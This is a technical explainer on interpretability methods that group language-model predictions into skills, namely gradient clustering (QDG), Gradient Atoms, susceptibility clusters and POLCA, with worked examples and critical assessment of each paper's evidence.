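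In a language model, similar texts also don't necessarily produce similar gradients. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) computed gradients for 500 pairs of sentences from a standard benchmark of semantic similarity, using Llama 2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The similarity of the sentences' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning) was a poor predictor of the similarity of their gradients. This rules out the possibility that gradient groups are just groups of texts on the same subject. It doesn't show that the gradients reflect skills, since noisy gradients would also correlate poorly with meaning.

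Gordon and colleagues instead group predictions by susceptibility, which measures how parts of the model respond when one prediction gets slightly more weight in the data. They note that the two approaches would be formally related if changing the weights in any direction always changed the loss, a condition that large networks are far from meeting.

### What the groups contain

Most groups are simpler than the ones for number sequences and line breaks. In the interview *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud mentions one group for the "t" in "don't" and another for a comma after "however".

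It is debatable whether these simple groups show skills. "However" often precedes a comma, so a table of word pairs would get many of these cases right. Michaud counts predicting this comma as a piece of knowledge that small models have, which the definition of a quantum allows. But grouping predictions by the last word and the next one would also produce the comma group. The number group is better evidence that QDG responds to more than repeated wording.

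Some groups have no visible theme. Michaud explains in the interview that the algorithm has to assign every prediction to a group, so some low-quality groups appear among the good ones. The paper doesn't report how many there are of each. When Michaud and colleagues displayed part of the table of similarities with the predictions sorted by group, some groups stood out as bright blocks, but others were much less distinct.

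They also applied QDG to TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They took 10,000 predictions with a loss below 1 bit, so the model gave each correct token a probability above 50%, and again split them into 400 groups. One group predicts "time" after "Once upon a". Another predicts the comma after phrases such as "A few moments later" and "Soon", and a third predicts the quotation mark that opens a character's speech.

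A fourth group in TinyStories is harder to explain by repeated wording. The model predicts a noun for something the story has already mentioned, such as a door that a boy has been looking at, a letter that a mother has just read aloud, or a wagon that a man has returned. The words differ, but each prediction requires the model to keep track of what the story is about. These predictions resemble copying, so QDG can apparently group some predictions of this kind despite its trouble with induction.

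All these judgements come from people reading lists of examples. Readers are good at finding a common theme in 25 short passages (the average size of a group), particularly if they all end in the same token. Michaud says that the clustering enforces discreteness, because it puts every prediction in exactly one group. Therefore only the contents of the groups, not their existence, can be evidence that the skills are separate.

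### The sizes of the groups

The groups can also be used to test the third conjecture, that how often quanta are used follows a power law. If each group corresponds to one quantum, its size should reflect how often text requires that quantum. The parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that a log-log plot of group size against size rank should be a straight line with a slope of about −1.08.

The result depends on how many groups the algorithm is set to produce, and the theory gives no way to choose that number. Michaud and colleagues therefore drew curves for many numbers of groups and measured the slope of their envelope, the outer edge that the curves form together. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24, so a group ten times further down the ranking is 17 times smaller, whereas the theory predicts 12 times. They estimate the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so they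 regard the measurement as compatible with the theory.

This estimate comes from a simulation with 1,000 artificial subtasks. The number of examples per subtask followed a power law, from 1,000 for the most common subtask to one for each of the rarest. Each subtask had a random direction, and each example's "gradient" was that direction plus random noise. For power-law slopes between −0.8 and −1.5, the envelope's slope followed the power law's, with errors of around 0.2.

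Some of the Pythia curves sag in the middle and then drop steeply, which a power law does not do. The simulated curves had the same shape when the gradients had 1,000 dimensions and the noise was strong, so noise and high dimension can bend a true power law into curves like the observed ones. But every simulated dataset had a power law built in, so the match can't show that there is one in the language data. Simulating other distributions of group sizes would show whether they produce similar curves too.

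This match requires a lot of noise. With the best-fitting settings, two examples of the same subtask have an expected cosine of only 0.2, or an angular similarity of 0.56, against 0.5 for unrelated examples. If Pythia's gradients are similarly noisy, many predictions that share a skill have gradients barely more similar than those of unrelated predictions, and QDG probably puts a good number of them in the wrong group.

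The parity task provided a test with real gradients and a known answer. The subtask frequencies had a slope of −1.4, but the group sizes had a slope of about −1.1. This error of 0.3 is larger than the one in the simulation. If QDG also made the slope for Pythia too shallow by 0.3, the true value would be about −1.5, which is further from the theory's prediction of −1.08 than the measured slope. A single artificial task is not enough to establish whether the same bias affects the Pythia result.

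An uncertainty of 0.2 is also large compared with the scaling exponent $\alpha$, which is the steepness of the slope minus 1. A slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 allows any $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44. In the theory, making a model ten times larger then removes between 9% and 64% of its excess loss. The measured group sizes are therefore compatible with the observed exponent and with very different ones.

A slope near −1 could also have other causes. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a slope close to −1, and most QDG groups collect predictions of a single token. The group sizes may therefore partly reflect word frequencies, whether or not quanta exist. The 10,000 predictions are also not a random sample of text, because Michaud and colleagues removed everything that the model predicted poorly or could copy. A group's size measures how common a behaviour is among the remaining predictions, which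 can differ from how often the model uses it.

Pythia-70M's easy predictions fall into a few large groups and many small ones, and the group sizes decline very roughly as a power law over a tenfold range of ranks. A group at rank 1,000 can contain at most ten predictions. Michaud calls the result very tentative in the interview, and it doesn't distinguish the quanta theory from competing theories.

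### The limits of clustering

Clustering assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum, which Michaud and colleagues consider unlikely. Suppose that a fourth prediction in the three-parameter example needs the skills behind (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in equal parts. Its normalised gradient is (0.42, 0.57, 0.71), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each of those two gradients. The prediction belongs equally to both groups, but the algorithm has to put it in one. Predicting a line break could easily be such a case, because it requires both a character count and the length of the next word.

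QDG compares every pair of predictions, so the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of predictions. Ten thousand predictions make about 50 million pairs, and 100,000 make about 5 billion. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used the same angular similarity to group 8,192 samples by the activity of features inside a model. In a larger experiment with gradients, spectral clustering of 100,000 samples was intractable, so the researchers used random projections to shorten each gradient to 30,000 numbers, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients, and applied k-means directly. This method can handle larger samples but still assigns each prediction to exactly one group.

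Choosing only successful predictions also limits what researchers can infer about scaling from the groups. In the Pythia models, tokens with a loss near zero are by far the most common, but they contribute little to the mean loss, most of which comes from tokens with a loss of roughly 5 to 10 bits. QDG therefore groups predictions that a larger model can barely improve, while the scaling curve mainly reflects the other predictions.

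### Looking for directions instead of groups

If a prediction can depend on several skills, its gradient might be a sum of several directions, one for each skill. The task is then to find a set of directions such that any gradient is a sum of just a few of them. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) proposed one such method, L3D, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*.

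L3D takes the gradient of the difference between the model's output for one sample and its output for another, randomly chosen one, instead of the gradient of the loss on the correct token. Two outputs usually differ even if the model is confident about both, so this gradient should remain informative when the loss is close to zero. L3D then learns one matrix that converts a gradient into scores for a set of directions, and another that rebuilds the gradient from the directions with the highest scores. Training minimises the difference between the original gradient and the rebuilt one.

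Chrisman and colleagues first tried this on a tiny network that compresses five input features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. L3D found five directions, one for each feature, which were almost parallel to the network's own encoding of the features. The rebuilt gradients had an error of 19%, which the researchers attribute to interference when several features are active at once. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for the matching feature. QDG's groups don't allow this kind of direct test. However, the researchers designed the network to have five features and set L3D to find five directions.

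### Gradient Atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applied a similar idea to a much larger model, Google's Gemma-3 4B IT, which has about 4 billion parameters. Rosser fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 5,000 instruction-response pairs covering arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, code and other tasks. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The analysis uses only the gradients of these 2.2 million added parameters.

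The algorithm starts with one gradient for each instruction and its response. Some directions in the space of weights affect the loss far more than others and would dominate any comparison. Rosser corrects for this with EKFAC, an approximation of the curvature of the loss, which also shortens each gradient from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800. Dictionary learning then approximates each corrected gradient $\hat g_i$ as a weighted sum of 500 directions, called atoms:

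$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} c_{ij}\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is an atom and $c_{ij}$ is its weight in example $i$. A penalty on the weights keeps most of them at zero. The typical atom was active in about 100 of the 5,000 examples, so each example had about ten active atoms on average, whereas QDG would have put each example in one group.

Rosser scored each atom by its "coherence", the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples in which the atom was strongest. Five atoms scored above 0.5: short factual answers, grammar editing, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the remaining 457 scored lower. More than 90% of the atoms therefore have little support by this measure. The most coherent ones match formulaic tasks whose responses look much alike.

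Converting an atom back into a change in the weights makes it possible to test whether it affects behaviour. Rosser did this for five atoms, adding and subtracting each at five strengths. For each atom, he wrote 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour, and counted how often it appeared:

| Behaviour | Coherence | Before the change | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
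| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The increase in bulleted lists is the most convincing result, since random damage to a model is unlikely to make it produce more of them. Decreases are weaker evidence. At high strengths, for example, the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent, and an incoherent model also stops answering yes or no. Code fell only to 28%, although Rosser writes that all five behaviours fell to near zero. The table shows the best of ten settings for each direction of change, and Rosser reports no comparison with random changes of the same size. Coherence scores were a poor guide to these effects, as the atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest scores of the five.

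Allowing several atoms per example removes the assumption that each example depends on one skill, but the researcher still chooses the number of skills. Grammar correction appears as three atoms and code as five. In each case, the atoms could be real subskills or pieces of one broad skill that the method split. The results also depend on the penalty. At a tenth of the chosen value, the typical atom was active in about 2,500 examples and mixed unrelated patterns, and at ten times the chosen value, every weight was zero.

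*Gradient Atoms* tells us little about what a model learns in pretraining, its initial training on general text. Each gradient covers a whole response instead of one token, the trainable parameters are added to a finished model, and the data are instructions with responses rather than ordinary text. Gemma could probably already answer trivia questions and write lists before Rosser fine-tuned it. The atoms describe how these examples would adjust that behaviour, which may differ from how the model first learned it.

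Other 2025 work on gradients has similar limits. Sridharan and colleagues group LoRA gradients to train a separate expert for each group of instructions. Rosser also cites Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, who recovered functional groupings from gradients with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 98.7% out of 100%, and used the groupings to allocate computation when a model answers questions. These results suggest that gradients separate broad kinds of tasks well. The skills behind single tokens in ordinary text are a harder case because nobody has a list of the correct groups to compare with.

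## Grouping predictions by how model components respond to them

QDG examines a model only at its trained weights. Gordon and colleagues instead alter the weights slightly, many times over, and record how the loss on each prediction changes along with the overall loss. Predictions that rely on the same parts of the model in the same way should show similar changes. Gordon's team uses a measure called susceptibility, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed from physics. In physics, it describes how strongly a material reacts to a weak outside influence, such as iron to a faint magnetic field. Both teams come from the research organisation Timaeus.

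### What a susceptibility measures

Take one attention head and make many slightly altered copies of it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For each copy, record two numbers. The first, $\phi_C$, is the rise in the model's mean loss, which shows how much harm the alteration did overall. The second is the loss on one particular prediction minus the mean loss. The susceptibility of head $C$ for that prediction is minus the covariance of these two numbers:

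$$\chi_{xy}^{C} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\ell_{xy}$ for the loss on token $y$ in context $x$, and $L$ for the mean loss. A covariance is positive if two numbers tend to be high in the same copies and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. With four altered copies and two made-up predictions, the numbers could look like this:

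| Copy | Rise in mean loss | Prediction A, loss minus mean | Prediction B, loss minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

Prediction A gets worse in the copies that reduce overall performance the most, as we would expect if the head helps to make it. Its covariance is 0.00175, so its susceptibility is −0.00175. Prediction B improves as the head gets worse, so its susceptibility is +0.00175. Baker and colleagues first subtract the head's average susceptibility over all predictions. They then interpret a negative value as a sign that the head supports the prediction, and a positive value as a sign that the head works against it.

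The formula also describes a response to a change in the data. Suppose that one prediction gets a little extra weight $h$ in the training text, so that the mean loss becomes $L + h(\ell_{xy} - L)$. Weight settings that do well on this prediction then become more likely, and the average of $\phi_C$ over all likely settings shifts. Baker and colleagues prove that the rate of this shift is the same covariance:

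$$\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle \phi_C \rangle\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

The angle brackets stand for the average, and $n\beta$ sets how strongly a low loss makes a weight setting more likely. Researchers can therefore estimate how a head would respond to slightly different data without retraining the model. However, the proof concerns an idealised probability distribution over weights, which ordinary training may not follow.

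Each prediction is represented by a vector with one number for each part of the model. Pythia-14M's vectors have 32 entries. Gordon and colleagues describe the parts as attention heads, but this model has only 24 of those. The total comes to 32 if it also includes the six layers that process each position separately and the two token tables. Counting this way also gives the right vector length for all the larger models they studied.

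### How the researchers alter the weights

The altered copies come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, each step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of text, pulls them back towards $w^*$, and adds a random disturbance:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi_t$$

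Here $\varepsilon$ is the step size, $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull and $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise. Over many steps, the weights move around near $w^*$, mostly at values with a low loss. Gordon and colleagues use a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

For Pythia-14M, they set $\gamma = 300$ and $n\beta = 3$ and took 100 draws, 55 steps apart, from each of four runs, giving 400 altered copies for each of the 32 parts. The alterations need not be tiny, because with $n\beta = 3$ a setting of the weights that raises the mean loss by 0.3 nats is still 41% as likely as one at the same distance from $w^*$ that leaves it unchanged.

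To check whether the loss affects the result, Gordon and colleagues repeated the procedure with $n\beta = 0$, which leaves only the noise and the pull. The parts then responded much more alike. A single shared direction accounted for 87% of the variation between predictions, compared with 71% before. The clustering found 288 groups instead of 510 and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. Sampling according to the loss therefore adds detail, although sampling without it still produces more than half as many groups.

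This control has become more important since *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reported a problem with SGLD in Pythia-1B. At the usual settings, the draws moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss no longer influenced the draws, essentially as in the control. The problem may be milder in a model with a seventieth of the parameters, but it casts doubt on susceptibilities from larger models.

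### Patterns in the text

Gordon and colleagues also have a theory of why predictions should form groups. They consider a table with a column for every possible context and a row for every token, where each entry is the true probability that the token comes next in that context. A singular value decomposition rewrites this table as a sum of simple patterns, called modes, in order of strength. Each mode consists of a context pattern, which measures how strongly each context takes part, and a token pattern, which shows which tokens the mode makes more or less likely.

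Their smallest example has three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop, and two possible next tokens:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Newline | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The decomposition gives two modes. The stronger one makes both tokens equally likely in all three contexts. The weaker one favours the capitalised word in context 1 and the newline in context 2, and has no effect in context 3, where either can follow.

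The propensity $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ of a prediction is the strength of context pattern $\alpha$ in its context multiplied by the strength of token pattern $\beta$ in its token. Gordon and colleagues prove that the susceptibility vector is a weighted sum:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

Here $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to a pair of patterns, and $\bar\chi$ is the same for every prediction, so two predictions with nearly the same propensities have nearly the same susceptibilities. The proof doesn't show that modes are the right patterns to use, though, because the same kind of sum exists for any complete set of mutually perpendicular patterns.

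They assume, rather than prove, that a cluster forms because its predictions share one dominant mode to which the model responds strongly. Nobody can check this directly for real text, since computing the modes would require the true probability of every token in every context. Predictions may also be close together because the model hasn't learned to tell them apart, or because 32 numbers can't express the difference between them.

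The small example also shows a difficulty with the assumption. Working out the propensities for a capitalised word in context 1 and a newline in context 2 gives:

| Context pattern from | Token pattern from | Capitalised word | Newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger mode | Stronger mode | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weaker mode | Weaker mode | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Stronger mode | Weaker mode | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Weaker mode | Stronger mode | 0.87 | −0.87 |

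Gordon and colleagues expect clear clusters when the propensities that combine two patterns of the same mode are much larger than the mixed propensities, which combine patterns of different modes. Here the same-mode propensities are identical for a capitalised word and a newline, and the mixed ones are just as large. Only the mixed propensities distinguish the two predictions, yet they fall in different clusters when grouped by Pythia-14M's responses. At least in this case, sharing the same dominant modes doesn't put predictions in the same cluster.

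### From directions to clusters

The first studies of susceptibilities looked for directions instead of groups. Baker and colleagues searched for the directions in which the susceptibility vectors varied most, using a model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads across two layers. The main direction, a response shared by all heads in a layer, accounted for 95% of the variation in one layer and 99% in the other. The next direction was the most informative, because it separated the induction heads from the rest in all four models that they trained from different starting weights, but it explained less than 2% of the variation.

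Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked the susceptibilities through training. They used a map that places similar vectors close together, and saw the induction circuit form on it, along with a previously unknown structure for counting spaces and other spacing tokens. Training runs with different starting weights developed in much the same way.

Gordon and colleagues then used clustering instead of searching for directions, in a model with 14 million parameters. They rescaled each part's responses to the same average and spread, and subtracted each prediction's average response across all parts. For example, the subtraction turns both (2, 3, 4) and (7, 8, 9) into (−1, 0, 1). This removes the shared response that would otherwise hide smaller differences, but also discards information about how strongly the model responds as a whole.

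They link each prediction to the 45 others with the most similar vectors, giving closer pairs stronger links, and look for sets with few links to the outside. The conductance of a set $S$ measures this:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\big(\mathrm{vol}(S),\ \mathrm{vol}(\bar S)\big)}$$

The numerator is the total strength of the links between $S$ and the remaining predictions $\bar S$. The volume of a set adds up the links of all its members, so a link between two members counts twice. For example, suppose that predictions A, B and C are all linked to each other, that D, E and F are too, and that a single link joins C to D. If every link has a strength of 1, then:

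| Set | Strength of links leaving | Volume of the set | Volume of the rest | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0.14 |
| A, B | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A, F | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

The natural group has the lowest value, and both removing a member and adding an outsider raise it.

There are too many possible sets of 780,000 predictions to try them all, so the algorithm picks one prediction at random and searches around it. It scores each prediction by its personalised PageRank, a variant of the measure Google developed for ranking web pages. This score is the share of time that a random walk from the starting prediction would spend there. At each step, the walk has a one in a thousand chance of jumping back to the start, and otherwise follows a link, usually a strong one. The algorithm sorts the predictions by score and cuts the list at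 the point where the predictions above the cut have the lowest conductance as a set. In the example, if B and C scored higher than the rest in a walk from A, the algorithm would select the set A, B, C.

What happens next depends on the size of the set:

- If it includes over 99% of the predictions that the walk reached (usually about 10,000), the starting point was in the dense middle of the data. The algorithm discards everything the walk reached.
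- If it has fewer than 20 members, the algorithm discards the starting point alone.
- Otherwise, the set becomes a cluster, and the algorithm removes its members before choosing a new starting point.

The search ends when less than 0.1% of the predictions remain. Unlike QDG, it doesn't require the researcher to choose the number of groups, but the researcher must set limits on their size. The published steps set no maximum for conductance, so a set can count as a cluster even if many of its links lead outside it. Gordon and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the settings made little difference, but that other changes could move the cluster boundaries.

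### What the 510 clusters contain

The predictions came from 13 parts of The Pile, with 60,000 from each. One part consists of maths problems, which make up a much larger share of this sample than of The Pile, so cluster size can't be used to estimate frequency of use.

Several clusters separate one token according to its function:

| Token | Function in one cluster | Function in another |
|---|---|---|
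| `*` | Multiplication | Mark for italic text |
| `(` | After the name of a function | Before a multiple-choice option |
| `$` | Start of a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language | End of a formula |
| `00` | Minutes in a time of day | Byte value in code |

Other clusters group different tokens with the same function. One has the letters h, u, y, o and w as variable names after a multiplication sign, and another has modal verbs such as "will", "must" and "should". Sentence openers are spread over several clusters. One contains "However", "Thus" and "Therefore", another contains "In", "At" and "Since", and a third contains only "These". Many clusters are as simple as QDG's comma after "however". Examples include "States" after "United" and "on" after "based".

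The line breaks that Michaud and colleagues found with gradients appear here too, as a cluster of newlines in legal documents with a fixed line width. The labels include neither continuing a numbered list nor copying from earlier in the text. Induction therefore seems hard to group with this method too, even though Baker and colleagues could detect the heads responsible for it.

Some clusters form sequences. In HTML, separate clusters cover the bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, attributes such as `class`, the equals sign and quotation mark after an attribute, the bracket that closes the tag, the start of the matching end tag, and the name inside it. Code has a similar sequence, from `if (` through the opening brace to indentations of four and eight spaces. Gordon and colleagues call these linked clusters, because the right token at one point depends on what came earlier. Predicting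 the name in an end tag requires remembering which tag is open. They identify the links by reading the examples, so the sequences show an order in the text and don't establish that one skill in the model relies on another.

### Unclustered predictions and the quality of the labels

The average cluster has 976 members, so the 510 clusters contain about 498,000 predictions if none overlap. That leaves around 36% of the 780,000 predictions outside any cluster, and for these the method offers no evidence that the model's behaviour is discrete. Most of them come from the dense middle, where the algorithm finds no boundaries. They may depend on several skills at once, on skills that have no clear boundary between them, or on differences that the 32 numbers don't capture.

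Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. One label is "Not clear", and another cluster has no description. The researchers also read 30 examples from each of 12 clusters and judged whether each example fitted the cluster's theme. In seven clusters, over 90% fitted, and only one cluster scored below 75%. The main text refers to a random sample of 30 clusters, but the detailed results cover these 12. The researchers chose most of the 12 for particular qualities, such as a clear meaning or a wide variety of tokens, though the randomly chosen ones all scored above 90%.

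These scores are somewhat generous because they leave out unclear examples and some themes are broad. Leaving out unclear examples gave a cluster of dashes a score of 93%, even though only 25 of its 30 examples fit. In another cluster, most examples are names inside HTML end tags, but at least four are the letter "b" in the codes that scientific papers use for their references. Both counted as correct because the theme was "closing tags or citations". The letter "b" is also the name of an HTML tag, which suggests that the model groups some predictions by token rather than by function.

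Gordon and colleagues support the clusters by showing that they partially match sparse autoencoder features and that most remain fairly distinct in larger models.

### Comparison with grouping by gradients

Both methods are meant to bring together predictions that the model makes in the same way, but they differ in almost every practical respect:

| | QDG | Susceptibility clusters |
|---|---|---|
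| Model | Pythia-70M | Pythia-14M |
| Predictions | 10,000, all with a low loss | 780,000, with any loss |
| Numbers per prediction | 18.9 million | 32 |
| Number of groups | 400, set in advance | 510, found by the algorithm |
| Predictions without a group | None | About 36% |
| Computation | A few hours on one graphics processor | Up to five days on 16 |

Susceptibilities take a lot of computation because each part of the model needs its own altered copies. With 400 copies for each of 32 parts, the 780,000 predictions require calculating about 10 billion losses. But this leaves only 25 million numbers to compare, far fewer than in QDG, which makes it practical to cluster far more predictions and to include those that the model gets wrong.

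However, this method loses detail within each model component. If two skills use the same heads to a similar degree, their predictions can have almost the same susceptibilities. For example, the successor head that also helps to complete acronyms could make those two skills hard to tell apart. A gradient can distinguish two skills within a head if the skills use different weights.

A prediction's gradient can also be large but contribute little to its susceptibility. Suppose that a head has a single weight and that the mean loss rises by $d^2$ when the weight moves by $d$ in either direction. If the loss on one prediction changes by $3d$, its gradient is large. But moves of $+d$ and $-d$ are equally likely, raise the mean loss equally, and change that prediction's loss in opposite directions, so their effects on the covariance cancel. Any curvature in the prediction's loss does affect the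 covariance. Real networks are less symmetrical, so the gradient keeps some influence, but the two methods can still group predictions differently.

Like QDG, the newer method puts each prediction in at most one group, but it can leave predictions that need two skills ungrouped.

### Later work

If a susceptibility predicts how a model responds to its data, researchers should be able to get the response they want by changing the data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in a small language model. They gave training examples more or less weight according to the direction associated with induction, which made the induction circuit form earlier or later. This is stronger evidence than a readable list of examples, because they intervened and tested a predicted effect. But they changed the data along a continuous direction, so the result doesn't show that the model learns any of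 the 510 clusters as a unit.

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) applies the measure to Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that follow a table of rules, to study whether it can reveal how a program works internally. Ji and colleagues studied a related question in the language model Pythia-1B. They first used interventions to find the parts that match brackets, then measured how sharply the model's predictions change when the weights of each part move. Across training checkpoints, changes in this sharpness correlated with changes in how much each part mattered for the task, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of that correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so a change in the shape of the loss is at best a rough guide to which part has learned something new.

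## Grouping predictions by when they are learned

If the loss on two predictions drops at the same point in training, the model may have just learned a skill that both require. Grouping predictions by this timing uses the model's training history, whereas gradients and susceptibilities usually describe its final weights.

Language models learn some things before others. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes a small model that first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer sequences, and then the induction circuit. Each stage covers many predictions, so if a model learns two predictions in the same stage, that is only weak evidence that they depend on the same skill.

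Grouping by timing can also mislead when a prediction is polygenic, because its loss may fall in several steps and match no single group. And if a model happens to learn two unrelated skills at the same time, their predictions end up in the same group.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a method meant to solve both problems. It splits each change in a prediction's loss among several directions in the space of weights. This should separate skills learned at the same time if learning them moves the weights in different directions, and a prediction that needs two skills can belong to a group along each direction. An early workshop version, *Loss in the Crowd* (2024), tested the method only on arithmetic, and the later paper also tests it on English text.

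### Splitting a change in loss by direction

A model with millions of parameters has millions of independent directions, so POLCA first selects a few. It chooses them using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, is the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. Kangaslahti and colleagues take this direction at an early checkpoint. At each later checkpoint, they remove everything that lies along the directions they already have and take the top eigenvector of what remains, so all the directions are perpendicular. The Hessian would have about 90 trillion entries for their smaller model, but they never write it out because they only need to multiply it by vectors.

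A direction in which the loss curves sharply may matter to many predictions, but training also tends to swing back and forth along such directions without making progress. The researchers therefore discard every direction along which the mean loss rises over the whole training run.

To first order, the change in the loss on prediction $x$ between two checkpoints is a sum over the directions $b$:

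$$\ell_x(\theta_{t+1}) - \ell_x(\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla \ell_x(\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\ \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at checkpoint $t$. The first factor is the slope of the loss along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights along $b$. Suppose that the weights move by 0.2 along direction 1 and by −0.1 along direction 2. Four made-up predictions could then change as follows:

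| Prediction | Slope along 1 | Slope along 2 | Change due to 1 | Change due to 2 | Total change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| C | −2.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| D | −5 | −10 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The loss on A, B and C falls by the same amount, so they can't be distinguished by loss alone. POLCA separates A from B and shows that C benefits from both movements. It also gives A and D the same change along direction 1, although the model has become no better at predicting D, so an improvement along one direction doesn't necessarily mean a better prediction.

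The full method adds a second-order term for the curvature. An earlier method, loss change allocation, does the same first-order calculation for individual weights instead of arbitrary directions.

### Dating a breakthrough

Kangaslahti and colleagues add up a prediction's changes along one direction from the start of training and call the resulting curve its projected loss. For each direction, they drop the predictions whose projected loss rises overall and cluster the remaining curves with HDBSCAN. This algorithm finds dense regions of similar curves and leaves out isolated ones as outliers. It determines the number of clusters, but the researchers set a minimum cluster size of 150 tokens for arithmetic and 300 for English.

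They date the breakthrough in a curve $f$ by looking for the sharpest bend:

$$\mathrm{break}(f) = \arg\max_t\ \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big] - \big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

They call a breakthrough hidden if its average date across a cluster falls after the loss as a whole has levelled off.

Kangaslahti and colleagues describe this formula as finding the start of a breakthrough, but as printed it finds the end of a drop. If the projected loss at four successive points is 0, 0, −1 and −1, the expression equals −1 at the second point, where the drop begins, and +1 at the third, where it is over. Even a gentle slope has a point where it bends most, so the formula returns a date for every curve, and a late date alone doesn't show that anything sudden happened.

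### Three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues ran the first test on a task with known skills, training a three-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. They followed 1,250 sums with four-digit answers, measuring every 20 training steps (5 in a table of settings). They took a new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50 over the 10,000-step run.

Each digit of the answer belongs to one of four positions, and some digits also require a carry. In 157 + 268 = 0425, for example, the model has to carry a 1 into both the tens and the hundreds. Clustering the plain loss curves largely recovered the positions, because the model learned them at different times, but it did not recover carrying. At most 51% of the tokens in any cluster involved a carry, close to the rate in random sums. If all digits are equally likely, 45% of sums need a carry into the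 tens and 49.5% need one into the hundreds.

With POLCA, the first direction isolated the thousands digit, and the second produced a cluster in which 90% of tokens involved a carry. The best cluster along any direction reached 97%. Kangaslahti and colleagues compared this with several alternatives:

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Share of all clustered carries it contains | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
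|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51% | 77% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52% | 96% | 0% |
| Squared slope along each direction | 66% | 95% | 28% |
| Loss change allocated to single weights | 79% | 77% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 66% | 3% |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 70% | 30% |
| POLCA, first-order only | 95% | 77% | 31% |
| POLCA | 97% | 74% | 36% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards POLCA. Plain loss gave only two clusters, while POLCA gave a separate set for each direction, and the table shows the best result from all of these sets. The researchers also chose clustering settings that performed well on this task. The extra sets can't explain the whole difference, though, because allocating the loss to 50 single weights allowed just as many and reached only 79%.

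Random directions produced a cluster with 90% carries, so finding this skill does not require carefully chosen directions. The carrying cluster may depend mostly on similar gradients, as in QDG, and less on the timing of a breakthrough, because two tokens with similar gradients get similar changes along any direction. Only 3% of the clusters from random directions had a hidden breakthrough, so a method can find the skill without finding the breakthrough that supposedly marks it.

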